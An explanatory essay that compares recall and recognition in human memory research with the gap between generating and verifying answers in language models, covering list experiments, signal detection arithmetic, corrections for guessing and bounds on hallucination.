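# Recognition and recall in human memory as an analogy for verification by language models

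## Recognition, recall and their counterparts in language models

Recall and recognition are two ways of using memory. A person recalls an item by producing it without being shown it, and recognizes an item by judging that the one they are shown is right or by picking it out of several. Psychologists have compared the two since at least the 1920s, and usually find that people recognize far more than they can recall.

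Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often show a similar pattern. A model that answers a question wrongly may still accept the right answer, and reject a wrong one, when asked to check it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this difference the generation-verification gap. Generation means producing an answer without being shown any candidates, and verification means accepting, rejecting or choosing among candidates that someone supplies. One possible explanation is that generation resembles recall and verification resembles recognition, so verification should be easier. How good this explanation is depends on why people find recognition easier, and on how much of the reason also applies to language models.

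### Testing memory

Memory tests come in four common formats. "Name the teachers you had at primary school" tests free recall, in which the person must search memory and produce the names without a cue. A cue is anything present during the test that helps the person reach a stored memory. "Who taught you maths in your last year?" tests cued recall, because the subject and the year narrow the search. "Did a Mr Hallam teach you?" is a yes/no recognition test. "Was it Hallam, Harmer or Hollis?" is a forced-choice recognition test, in which the person must pick one of the names. All three names are candidates, and the two wrong ones are distractors.

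Laboratory studies of memory usually test people on a list. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell describe the standard recognition procedure in *Recognition Memory*. People study a series of words, objects or pictures, wait a while, and then go through a mixture of studied and new items, saying whether each was in the series. In the forced-choice version, they see several items at once and pick the one they studied. In cued recall, people usually study pairs of words, and the experimenter later shows one word of each pair and asks for the other.

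People are very good at recognition. In 1967 Roger Shepard showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each, then tested them on pairs of one old picture and one new. They chose the old one 98 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for single words and 88 per cent for short sentences. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five students 10,000 photographs at a rate of 2,000 a day. On 160 test pairs, the students chose correctly 83 per cent of the time, averaging 27.2 errors.

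These figures concern recognition alone. For a comparison with recall, the more useful experiment is a smaller one in the same paper, in which Standing gave both tests to the same people on the same list. Ten students watched 200 ordinary English words go by, one every five seconds. They then had 40 minutes to write down as many as they could, and on average they got 24.5 right. After that came 40 forced-choice trials, each with one word from the list and one new word, on which they made 6.55 errors and so chose correctly about 84 per cent of the time. Someone who remembered nothing would still get half of such trials right by guessing. Standing allowed for this by doubling the errors, on the reasoning that every unlucky guess has a lucky one to match it. That left an estimate of 134.5 words held in memory, five and a half times the number recalled. He repeated the procedure with other groups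 of ten and other materials:

| Material (200 items) | Items recalled correctly | Items in memory, estimated from recognition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 51.6 | 175 | 3.4 |
| Words, seen | 24.5 | 134.5 | 5.5 |
| Words, heard | 37.5 | 142.5 | 3.8 |
| Nonsense syllables | 11.25 | 48.5 | 4.3 |

The recognition test always came second, so the words a student had just written down were fresh in mind. But those words made up only about an eighth of the list, too few to account for a gap of this size. The correction for guessing is more doubtful, because it treats each item as either wholly remembered or wholly forgotten. Recognition also doesn't always exceed recall. Tulving (1968) reported in *When is recall higher than recognition?* that people can fail to recognize words that they had learned to recall perfectly in pairs.

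### Search, then judgement

Around 1970 several psychologists, including Walter Kintsch and the pair John Anderson and Gordon Bower, arrived at much the same explanation, the two-stage theory. According to this theory, a person recalling a word from a list first searches memory for candidates, then judges whether each one was on the list and reports those that pass. In a recognition test the experimenter supplies the candidate, so the person only has to judge it. Recall can therefore fail during the search as well as during the judgment.

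A line of arithmetic makes the claim exact. Suppose the search reaches a given word with probability *s*, and the judgement accepts the word, once it is in view, with probability *j*. Then

recognition = *j*, and recall = *s* × *j*.

Since *s* cannot be larger than 1, recall can never exceed recognition. In Standing's figures for words on a screen, *j* is about 0.67 (134.5 out of 200) and recall is about 0.12, so *s* is about 0.18. The students' search therefore reached fewer than one in five of the words they would have accepted on sight. Both the calculation and the theory assume that people judge equally well and equally strictly in both tests.

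Kintsch's evidence for two separate stages came from variables that affect recall and recognition differently. The best known is how common a word is: people recall common words better than rare ones, but recognize rare words better. This pattern is hard to explain if both tests depend on a single memory strength. The two-stage account explains it this way: many associations lead to a common word, so it is easy to find, but people have seen it so often that it is hard to tell whether it was on this particular list.

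*A propositional theory of recognition memory* (Anderson and Bower, 1974), which restates and amends Anderson and Bower's theory of two years earlier, proposes that people judging a word don't have to search for the word itself but do have to search memory for evidence that it was on the list. A person in a list experiment knew the word "dog" long before the experiment began, so recognizing it means deciding that one of the past contexts in which it appeared was the list under test. Memory may hold a direct record of that ("in this list I studied *dog*"), and then the person is certain. It may instead hold only fragments, for instance that the person's stomach was gurgling when the word appeared. If the person also remembers that their stomach gurgled throughout that list and at no other time, they can infer that "dog" was probably on it. Similarly, someone may remember seeing "cat" in red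 ink and know that the whole list was in red. Confidence then reflects how much evidence the person can find.

Yonelinas and colleagues divide the judgement differently, into recollection (retrieving details of an occasion, such as where one met somebody) and familiarity (only the sense of having met them). Other psychologists argue that recollection is just strong familiarity. Yonelinas and colleagues respond that some experimental conditions change one but not the other, which is hard to explain with a single scale of strength.

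If search and judgement are separate, a person can fail to recall something that is still in memory. People seem to be aware of this. When they cannot answer a question, they often predict that they would recognize the answer. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, following work that Joseph Hart published in 1965. To test it, experimenters ask a question, have anyone who fails predict whether they would recognize the answer, and then show the answer among distractors to see whether the prediction was right. In the related tip-of-the-tongue state, a person is sure that they know a word but cannot produce it at that moment. Deliberate effort, such as thinking of related things or of the place where they learned the word, often brings it to mind.

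### Putting the same questions to a model

A language model is a neural network that its developers train on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After reading a question, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks a token, either the most probable or one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of getting a particular answer *y*, made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, to a question *x* is therefore a product:

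P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

If each token of a four-token answer has a probability of 0.9, a model produces the full answer only 66 per cent of the time. The risk is rarely spread so evenly across tokens. Once a model has produced the first half of an unusual surname, the second half is usually close to certain, so most of the difficulty is in starting correctly.

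When a model is given a candidate answer, it does not have to find the start of the answer itself. One method is to run the question and the candidate through the model together and read off the probability it assigns to each token of the candidate. Repeating this for several candidates shows which one scores highest, without the model generating any text. The more common method puts the candidate into the question. Davidson and colleagues contrast "What is the capital of France?" with "Is Paris the capital of France?", which the model can answer with just "true" or "false". A multiple-choice question works the same way, with the letter of an option as the reply.

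An open question corresponds to recall, a true/false question to yes/no recognition, and a multiple-choice question to forced-choice recognition. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it scores the right option above the others, but for a true/false question it also needs a threshold of plausibility above which it says "true". Davidson and colleagues find the same difference in older work on databases of facts, where one task is to rank possible facts against each other and another is to label each fact true or false. Yonelinas and colleagues explain that people taking a yes/no test also have to settle how strong a memory must be before they say "old", whereas in a forced choice they only have to pick the item that feels strongest. Acceptance bias, a tendency to say yes to anything, can therefore distort a true/false score without affecting a multiple-choice score.

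Davidson and colleagues give the difference in format as one likely reason for the gap between verification and generation in models. Verification requires a choice between very few tokens, while generation requires getting a whole sequence right from the full vocabulary. However, their procedure tells the model to write out its reasoning before it replies true or false, so verification can include generation, because the model can produce its own answer and compare it with the candidate. A reply without reasoning is closer to the bare judgement of the two-stage theory.

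The open question is also an imperfect match for recall. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary of research at Google, define recall in a model as retrieving encoded facts "without external cues", and recognition as identifying the correct fact among alternatives. But any question is a cue. The paper behind the summary, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), uses the example "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" (Oasis). The question includes the club's name and the fact that the answer is a band, so a psychologist would class it as cued recall. Free recall has hardly any counterpart in these tests.

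Calderon and colleagues' test of whether a model has a fact at all is also, in the vocabulary of memory research, cued recall, but with a much richer cue. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given text like the training text that contained it. They give the model the part of a Wikipedia article that leads up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and have it either complete the sentence or answer a question that replaces the sentence. Their central contrast, between facts that a model has encoded and facts that it can recall, therefore compares recall from a good cue with recall from a poor one. Their benchmark also tests recognition, with four multiple-choice questions for each of 2,150 facts. Each question offers the right answer beside three distractors of the same type and a similar theme.

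### "Was it on the list?" and "Is it true?"

Using the names recall and recognition for both the human experiments and the model tests hides a difference between them. A list experiment tests whether a person remembers that an item occurred on a certain occasion. Yonelinas and colleagues therefore call such tests episodic, and they are careful with the word "familiar". Someone can know that an animal is a dog, and find dogs familiar in the everyday sense, without having met that particular dog before. Participants in Standing's experiment already knew the 200 words and had to remember that those were the ones they had just been shown.

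In a list experiment, people judge whether a word appeared on a particular list, whereas in a model test, the model judges whether a claim is true. The distractors in a list experiment are ordinary words that were not on the list, while those in a model test are false statements. This difference matters most for familiarity. If a word seems recent, that is decent evidence that it was on the list. But a sense that "London" and "France" belong together is no evidence that London is the capital of France, since many texts mention both. A verifier that relied only on familiarity could therefore do well in a list experiment and badly at judging facts.

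A general knowledge quiz is the better human parallel for a model test, because people also answer it from what they know about the world. Calderon and colleagues cite two phenomena that occur in such quizzes, the tip of the tongue and the feeling of knowing. Standing's ratios do not apply to model tests, because they measure memory for a list that people saw once, minutes earlier.

Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari, with ten paraphrased sentences for each fact. These facts are true only in the sense that they appeared in the training sentences, so "is it true?" and "was it in the material?" have the same answer. The researchers still asked the model whether a statement was true, as in a quiz, but they knew exactly what it was trained on and how often, as a psychologist does with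 a study list.

### How far the comparison goes in print

Davidson and colleagues limit the analogy to one of three situations in which models check better than they produce. They distinguish the situations by what the model verifies, how cleanly one can measure success, and how directly one can trace the ability to particular training data.

They bring in recall and recognition when discussing the factual gap, which concerns single facts, and give the example of remembering a name versus picking it from a list. They write that "dual-process" models in cognitive science propose partly distinct mechanisms for the two. The label is a little misleading, as memory researchers mostly use it for recollection and familiarity, which are both processes within recognition, but the citations include Anderson and Bower's 1972 theory, which fits the distinction between recall and recognition. They also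 draw a parallel with statistics, where learning the boundary between right and wrong answers is generally easier than learning the whole distribution of questions and answers, much as a person can tell a cat from a dog without being able to draw either.

The computational gap concerns problems such as a sudoku, where checking a completed grid takes a minute but solving the puzzle may take an hour. Davidson and colleagues trace it to the distinction in computer science between P, the problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check efficiently. They describe generating as "provably harder" than checking for many problems, but nobody has proved this for the problems at the centre of the P-versus-NP question, though most computer scientists believe it. The gap has little to do with memory, since someone with perfect recall of everything they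 had ever read would still find it harder to solve a sudoku than to check a solution.

The aesthetic gap is between judging quality and producing it. A reader can see that Shakespeare is good without being able to write like him, and a model can prefer a stronger model's output to its own without being able to match it. There is no objective measure to settle whether such a preference is right, and the training data behind it are presumably spread even more widely than those behind reasoning. Because the gaps differ in these ways, evidence about one is poor evidence about another. For example, a model that reliably spots mistakes in a proof may not recognize the name of a band.

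Calderon and colleagues study only factual knowledge. They compare a fact that a model has encoded but cannot produce to a word on the tip of the tongue, and the "thinking" text that models write before answering to the effort people make to recall the word. They also compare cases where a model fails an open question but answers the multiple-choice version correctly to the feeling of knowing. This comparison is looser than the others, because the feeling of knowing is a prediction that a person makes before seeing any options, and the multiple-choice test has no such step. The test shows that the model picks the right answer, which is the outcome that a person with the feeling predicts.

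They claim a functional parallel, meaning that people and models succeed and fail in a similar pattern, whatever their internal processes. They explicitly do not claim that models "implement human-like cognitive processes". They do suggest a common cause, which is that a gap between encoding and recall may arise in any system that stores and recalls information under different conditions.

Davidson and colleagues' account of the factual gap, in which generation has to get more steps right, resembles the two-stage theory of memory. Calderon and colleagues' suggestion instead emphasizes the match between learning and test. This is close to Tulving's explanation of his own result, that people do better at recall than at recognition when the cues in the recall test give better access to what they have stored. The two-stage theory has trouble explaining how a person can recall a word but fail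 to recognize it. If the match of cues decides, the same thing should happen in a language model, which would correctly complete a sentence from its training text and then reject the same answer in an unfamiliar true/false question.

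## Why recognition scores come out higher: competitors, guessing and bias

A question with four options is easier than the same question without them, even for someone who remembers the answer equally well in both cases. The options rule out nearly every wrong answer that might have come to mind, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. A higher recognition score is therefore weak evidence of a separate ability until we know how much of the difference the test format would produce by itself.

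### Strength and rivals

Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from engineers studying faint signals in noise, gives a way to calculate this. In this theory, each candidate evokes a memory signal whose strength varies at random. On average, the signal is d′ (pronounced "d prime") units stronger for right answers than for wrong ones, where the unit is the standard deviation of the strengths. At a d′ of 0, a person can't tell right answers from wrong ones. At a d′ of 2, a typical right answer evokes a stronger signal than about 98 per cent of wrong ones.

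In a forced-choice test with *m* options, the person picks the strongest candidate. The probability that it is the right one is

P(correct) = ∫ φ(*x* − d′) Φ(*x*)^(*m*−1) d*x*,

where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution, Φ(*x*) is the share of that curve below *x*, and the integral runs over all values of *x*. For each possible strength *x*, φ(*x* − d′) measures how likely the right answer is to have that strength, and Φ(*x*)^(*m*−1) is the probability that all the wrong answers fall below it.

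With two options there is a shortcut. The difference between the two strengths has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability is Φ(d′/√2). For a d′ of 2 this is Φ(1.41), or 92 per cent. Larger numbers of options need a computer, or the approximation that Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, worked out for up to 1,000 options, which stays within a quarter of a percentage point of the exact value. For a d′ of 2 it gives:

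| Options | Correct | Correct by guessing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 50% |
| 4 | 82% | 25% |
| 8 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 64 | 38% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 0.1% |

One can treat an open question as a choice among all the answers that might come to mind. Someone whose memory gives a d′ of 2 would get 92 per cent of two-option questions right, but only 12 per cent of open questions if each had a thousand such answers. These figures are an illustration, since nobody knows how many competing answers a real question has.

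The same arithmetic can produce a gap as large as those in real experiments. Standing's students picked the studied word on 84 per cent of two-option trials, which implies a d′ of about 1.4. With that d′, a choice among roughly 150 words would be correct 12 per cent of the time, and the students recalled 12 per cent of the list. Free recall isn't a series of separate choices, so the match isn't evidence that memory works this way. But we can't tell from the two scores alone whether recall involves a search that recognition skips, as the two-stage theory holds, or only more competition. Kintsch's finding about common and rare words is stronger evidence for a separate search.

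The formula assumes that strengths follow a bell curve, that they vary equally for right and wrong answers, and that each candidate's strength is independent of the others'. Real memories don't fully match these assumptions. Under this theory, the results of list experiments described by Yonelinas and colleagues imply that strengths vary more among studied items than among new ones.

The assumption that all wrong answers are equally weak on average is a more serious problem for language models. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can rule out "Banana" as the French capital far more easily than "London". If the wrong answer in a two-option question has an average strength of 1 instead of 0, the score falls from 92 to 76 per cent, which is lower than the score with three weak distractors. One hard distractor, close enough to the right answer to be mistaken for it, can lower the score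 more than several easy ones. The formula also assumes that the strongest candidate always wins, but a program that picks a model's tokens at random will sometimes produce a weaker one.

### Correcting for guesses

The chance level of a test is the score that guessing alone would earn. Suppose someone knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. On questions with *m* options they score *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*, and solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

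*k* = (*p* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*).

With two options, this correction is the same as Standing's method of doubling the errors. Suppose a model correctly answers 40 per cent of a set of open questions and 55 per cent of the same questions when given four options. Guessing can account for the whole difference, because the corrected score is (0.55 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.40, so the higher score doesn't show that the model recognizes answers it can't produce. If it had scored 70 per cent with options, its corrected score would be 60 per cent. Its verification advantage, the amount by which verification exceeds generation on the same questions after allowing for chance, would then be 20 points.

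Some exams correct for guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), mentions earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams, and proposes similar marking for language models. Each question would state a confidence level *t*, a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" would score zero. Answering would then raise the expected score only if the model is more than *t* confident. If *t* is 1/*m*, the penalty is 1/(*m* − 1), or a third of a point with four options, and someone who answers every question scores exactly *k* on average.

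Under ordinary marking, a blank scores no higher than a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better choice. But models don't always guess, and they may guess in one format and not the other. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, declined to answer most open questions on obscure topics but didn't decline to verify answers to them. Part of the gap between such a model's recall and recognition scores may come from a difference in its willingness to answer.

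The correction also assumes that guesses are random. A model that can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the others will score 50 per cent, which the correction turns into 33 per cent, even though the model may be unable to produce any of the answers. In signal detection theory, a d′ of 2 gives a corrected score of 84 per cent with two options, 76 per cent with four and 12 per cent with a thousand. The correction does not remove the benefit of having fewer competitors, so even a large verification advantage can come from the test format.

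### Accepting too readily

A true/false question presents only one candidate. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* (2025) compares this kind of test to a police "showup", in which a witness sees a single suspect. The answer therefore depends on the person's threshold for answering "true" as well as their memory. Someone with a low threshold accepts most of the correct candidates but also many wrong ones. This acceptance bias can make a poor judge look good on a test that consists mostly of correct candidates.

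One remedy for response bias is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right candidates accepted and the share of wrong candidates rejected. Someone who says yes to everything scores 100 per cent on the first and 0 per cent on the second, so their balanced accuracy is 50 per cent. Yonelinas and colleagues give an example with two groups of people who study pictures. Group A recognizes 78 per cent of the studied pictures but also says "old" to 35 per cent of the new ones. Group B recognizes 60 per cent of the studied pictures and says "old" to 10 per cent of the new ones. Judged by the studied pictures alone, group A has the better memory, but its balanced accuracy is 71.5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for group B.

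Balanced accuracy still depends on the threshold. With a d′ of 2, a threshold halfway between the average strengths of wrong and right answers gives 84 per cent accuracy on both kinds of candidate. Lowering the threshold to the average strength of wrong answers raises accuracy on right candidates to 98 per cent but lowers it on wrong ones to 50 per cent, so balanced accuracy falls to 74 per cent. The same memory would score 92 per cent on a two-option test, which needs no threshold.

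Yonelinas and colleagues therefore recommend measuring recognition at several thresholds, for example by asking people how confident they are in each answer, and plotting the results as a curve. In their example, the two groups could still have equally good memories, because both results fit a single curve if the strengths of studied pictures vary about 1.7 times as much as those of new ones.

Davidson and colleagues calculate the bias in language models as the share of right candidates accepted minus the share of wrong candidates rejected. They find that it grows when OpenAI's models reason for longer.

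### How often the proposed answer is wrong

Balanced accuracy gives right and wrong candidates equal weight, but the people who ask a model to check something may be right much more often than wrong. Davidson and colleagues allow for this with a measure that they call verification utility. They write α for the share of proposed answers that are wrong, and define the utility as

(1 − α) × (share of right answers accepted) + α × (share of wrong answers rejected) − max(α, 1 − α).

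The last term is the score of a verifier that ignores the question and always gives the reply that is more often correct. If users are wrong one time in ten, α is 0.1, and a verifier that always answers yes is correct 90 per cent of the time. A useful verifier must therefore exceed 90 per cent. At an α of 0.5, it must exceed only 50 per cent, and the utility is balanced accuracy minus a half.

Their results for GPT 5.4 on the scores of American basketball games from around 2013 show how much α matters. The model accepted 80 per cent of the right scores and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones. If half of the scores that users propose are wrong, it is correct 84 per cent of the time, 34 points better than always giving the same answer. If only a tenth are wrong, it is correct 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 81 per cent of the time, nine points worse than always saying yes. It beats a fixed reply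 only when between about 19 and 87 per cent of the proposed scores are wrong.

A verifier can improve its score by adjusting its threshold to α. *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables* (2024), a paper on theories of recognition, reports that psychologists expect people to lower their threshold when a larger share of the test items are old, while their d′ stays the same. With a d′ of 2 and an α of 0.1, a verifier is correct 93 per cent of the time at the best threshold and 84 per cent at the halfway threshold. A verifier may therefore miss the 90 per cent bar simply because it doesn't know how reliable its users are.

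Verification utility can't be compared directly with generation accuracy, because even a perfect verifier reaches a utility of only 0.5 when α is 0.5. GPT 5.4's utility at that setting is 0.34. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.68, the same figure as the correction for guessing. When Davidson and colleagues asked the model for the basketball scores directly, it got 50 per cent right, so its verification advantage is 18 points. Without the rescaling, it would seem to generate better than it verifies.

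Competition among answers could still explain this advantage. Accepting 80 per cent of right answers and rejecting 88 per cent of wrong ones implies a d′ of about 2. With that d′, the model would choose the right answer over about 30 rivals half the time. There are many more than 30 possible basketball scores, though most of them may be too implausible to compete. Alternatively, the model may have memorised some results perfectly and others not at all, and a single d′ would then describe it badly.

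### Errors in judging and errors in generating

Kalai and colleagues prove a relation between the two kinds of score for base models. These models have learned to predict text from a large body of examples (pretraining) but have not yet had the further training that makes them useful assistants.

They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and define a test of validity. Half of the test items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training data, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model's own probabilities provide the judgements. A text counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

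generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Generation error is the probability that the model produces an error, and judging error is the share of test items it misjudges. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training data.

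The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. When the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. The error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error. The other misjudgement is rejecting a valid text. If δ is small, the model gives the texts it rejects about as much total probability as they have in the training data. It gives each of them at most 1/|*E*|, so the valid ones account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

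Kalai and colleagues' main example is birthdays. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.005. A model that misjudges 10 per cent of the items on a test about birthdays must therefore give wrong dates at least 19 per cent of the time, minus δ. Facts like these follow no pattern, so misjudgements are hard to avoid. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

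The factor of two does not mean that generating is twice as hard as judging. Random replies on the validity test are wrong half the time, whereas a random birthday is almost always wrong, so the doubling puts the two error rates on the same scale. Rearranging the bound makes this clearer:

share of valid outputs ≤ (2 × balanced accuracy − 1) + |*V*|/|*E*| + δ.

The expression in brackets is the correction for guessing with two options. So if we ignore the two small terms, a base model's verification advantage can't be negative, just as recall can't exceed recognition in the two-stage theory.

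The bound assumes that the training data contain no errors, but this does little harm, since such errors would probably lead the model to make more mistakes. Calibration matters much more. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability overall could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can undo this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that a model with good later training should not make up facts and should therefore be poorly calibrated (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, 2026). For such a model, δ may be so large that the bound does not rule out any error rate. False statements are therefore not inevitable. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know"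 would never make an error, though it would predict ordinary text very badly.

When a question has exactly one right answer among *C* options and "I don't know" is not allowed, the bound has a version without δ, in which the generation error is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the judging error at the best threshold. This factor is 1 with two options and 1.5 with four, and it approaches 2 as *C* grows. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this bound by choosing the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so that the probability of accepting an answer equals the probability of generating it.

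Both versions set a minimum for the generation error, given the judging error. A model that judged every item correctly could still generate badly, so we can't predict the size of a verification advantage from the bound. The errors in the validity test are also random, so they are easier to reject than the mistakes a model would make itself.

More importantly, the judgements in the proof are computed directly from the model's probabilities of generating each answer. Asking a chatbot "Is this person's birthday the 4th of March?" is a different test, because the model has to process a new question that contains the date, and the proof doesn't connect the model's reply to its probability of producing the date itself. A model could therefore generate a right answer and reject it when asked without violating the bound, much as Tulving's participants failed to recognize words they could recall.

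## When people recall what they fail to recognize, and the same test on a language model

In the experiment Tulving reported in 1968, sixteen students learned 48 pairs of short English words, like TOOTH-ACHE, AIR-PORT and HOME-STEAD. A student saw the first word of a pair, tried to say the second, and then saw both. Each student repeated the pack until they had given all 48 second words correctly in two consecutive rounds, which took between five and nine rounds in total. Tulving then gave the students a sheet of 96 words in alphabetical order and asked them to tick the ones they had just learned, with no time limit. Half were the student's own 48 second words, and the other half were the second words from a parallel list with the same first words (TOOTH-PICK, AIR-CRAFT, HOME-SICK).

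On average the students ticked 43.4 of their own 48 words and 0.87 of the others. Nobody ticked all 48, although everyone had just recalled them all twice in a row. Bahrick and Bahrick in 1964 and Lachman and Field in 1965 had also reported better recall than recognition, but in those studies the experimenters set the pace of the recognition test, so people may have lacked the time to consider each word.

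Each word was a correct answer for eight of the students and a distractor for the other eight, and Tulving concluded that response bias could not have affected the scores. The design cancels out any preference for particular words but not general caution, and these students ticked fewer than one wrong word each on average. In signal detection terms, their d′ was about 3.4 and their threshold for ticking a word was well above the halfway point. With a halfway threshold, they would have ticked about 95.5 per cent of the correct words instead of 90, and in a forced choice between one old word and one new one, they would have been right about 99 per cent of the time. Caution may therefore explain half of the shortfall, and a forced-choice test would have hidden nearly all of it.

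Tulving's explanation was that the two tests used different cues. In the recall test, the student saw TOOTH and had to produce ACHE. In the recognition test, ACHE appeared alone and could just as easily suggest a headache. He expected that without the cues, the students would have recalled far fewer words than they recognized, and that with TOOTH printed beside ACHE, they would have recognized at least as many as they recalled. His rule was that recall can't exceed recognition when the cues are identical, but can when they differ.

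This rule matters for language models because a true/false question usually keeps the cue from the open question and adds a candidate answer. For example, "Is Paris the capital of France?" keeps the cue from "What is the capital of France?" and adds "Paris". If the rule holds for models, they should verify answers at least as well as they generate them, unless the change in wording makes the cue ineffective.

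### Encoding specificity

Tulving and Donald Thomson found a much larger effect in 1973. People studied words in capitals, each beside a loosely related cue, such as *whisky* beside WATER. The experimenters then showed them a different word that was strongly related to the capitalised word, such as *lake*, and asked them to write down whatever it brought to mind. People often wrote "water". Next, they looked over their own answers and marked any word they remembered from the study list. Finally, they saw *whisky* again and tried to recall the capitalised word that went with it.

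People recognized only 24 per cent of the studied words that they had written down themselves, but they recalled 63 per cent when given the original cues. The two-stage theory can't explain this. Once someone has written "water", the search is over and only the judgement remains. If *j* is 0.24, then recall, which is *s* × *j*, can be 24 per cent at most. Recall of 63 per cent would require an *s* of 2.6, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

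The comparison is imperfect. The 24 per cent covers only words that people wrote down, and the distractors were the other words that *lake* had brought to mind, so any of them might have seemed familiar. A strict threshold would lower recognition here as it did in 1968. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 39 points.

Tulving and Thomson explained the result by encoding specificity, the principle that a cue helps people retrieve an item only if they stored the connection between the two when they learned the item. *Lake* is strongly associated with water, but people had learned WATER with *whisky*. The candidate in a recognition test is also a cue. Someone who stored WATER as something to add to whisky may not retrieve that memory from the word alone if they read it as the contents of a lake.

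Lancaster University's glossary entry *Encoding specificity* gives the example of someone who learns "tree" in "apple tree" and then finds it harder to recognize in "family tree". It also notes that the psychologist Harry Hollingworth proposed much the same idea in 1928, calling it "reinstatement of stimulating conditions".

### Famous surnames

These experiments all tested memory for a list. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, looked for the same failure in general knowledge, which is closer to what a language model draws on when it answers a factual question. His 54 students studied nothing beforehand. They read 32 surnames and circled the ones they thought belonged to people famous before 1950. Half of the 32 were distractors, such as Bedford and Turnbull. A few pages later, the students saw a first name and a description, such as Jefferson, President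 of the Confederacy during the American Civil War, and tried to fill in the surname.

The students had failed to circle 53.4 per cent of the names they later recalled, and overall they recalled significantly more names than they had recognized. Muter considered whether they had been more cautious in the recognition test. But they had circled 9 per cent of the distractors, and these mistakes outnumbered the wrong surnames in the recall test by more than two to one. He also asked whether anyone had recognized a name but not circled it because the person seemed too recent or not famous enough, and nobody had.

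The pattern matched earlier list experiments. Tulving and Wiseman had gathered 40 conditions from 12 such experiments in 1975 and found that they lay close to a single curve:

share of recalled words that people recognize = *r* + 0.5 × (*r* − *r*²),

where *r* is the share of all target words that they recognize. If people recognize half of the targets, the curve gives 62.5 per cent for the targets that they also recall. The original two-stage theory implies 100 per cent, because a recalled word must already have passed the judgement. If the two abilities had nothing to do with each other, the figure would be 50 per cent. Knowing that someone can recall a word therefore says surprisingly little about whether they will recognize it. Muter's names fell near the same curve, though with only sixteen names he had just four points to plot.

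He used the result to choose between two explanations of recognition failure. In Tulving's episodic theory, studying a word leaves a unique memory trace of that event, and a cue works if it matches the trace. Tagging theory amends the two-stage theory, to which Anderson and Bower contributed. In tagging theory, a word with several meanings has several entries in memory, called nodes, and studying the word puts a tag on one of them. A person who sees "water" in the recognition test automatically goes to one of its nodes and rejects the word if that node is untagged. In the recall test, another cue may lead them to the tagged node.

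Muter argued that tagging theory covers the surnames without any change, as long as the tag marks fame instead of recent study. "Davis" leads to one node for the Confederate president and to others for any Davises the reader knows. Episodic theory has more trouble because nobody studied a list, so no event left a unique trace. He concluded that such traces aren't needed to explain recognition failure, and that it might be simpler to drop the distinction between the two kinds of memory.

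If recognition fails because people reach the wrong node, as tagging theory holds, it shouldn't fail for a name with only one node. Muter (1984) tested this prediction in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*. He gave 24 students 24 common famous surnames, such as Cooper, and 24 famous surnames that did not appear in the Toronto telephone directory, such as Kierkegaard, mixed with 48 distractors of the same two kinds.

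| | Common surnames | Unique surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Famous names recognized | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| Distractors accepted | 14.9% | 5.4% |
| Recalled names not recognized | 35% | 1.4% |

For the unique names, recognition failed in only two of about 140 recalls. One student recalled Atatürk without having circled the name, and another did the same with Curie. The students recognized about the same share of both kinds of name, so the difference isn't due to one kind being easier to recognize.

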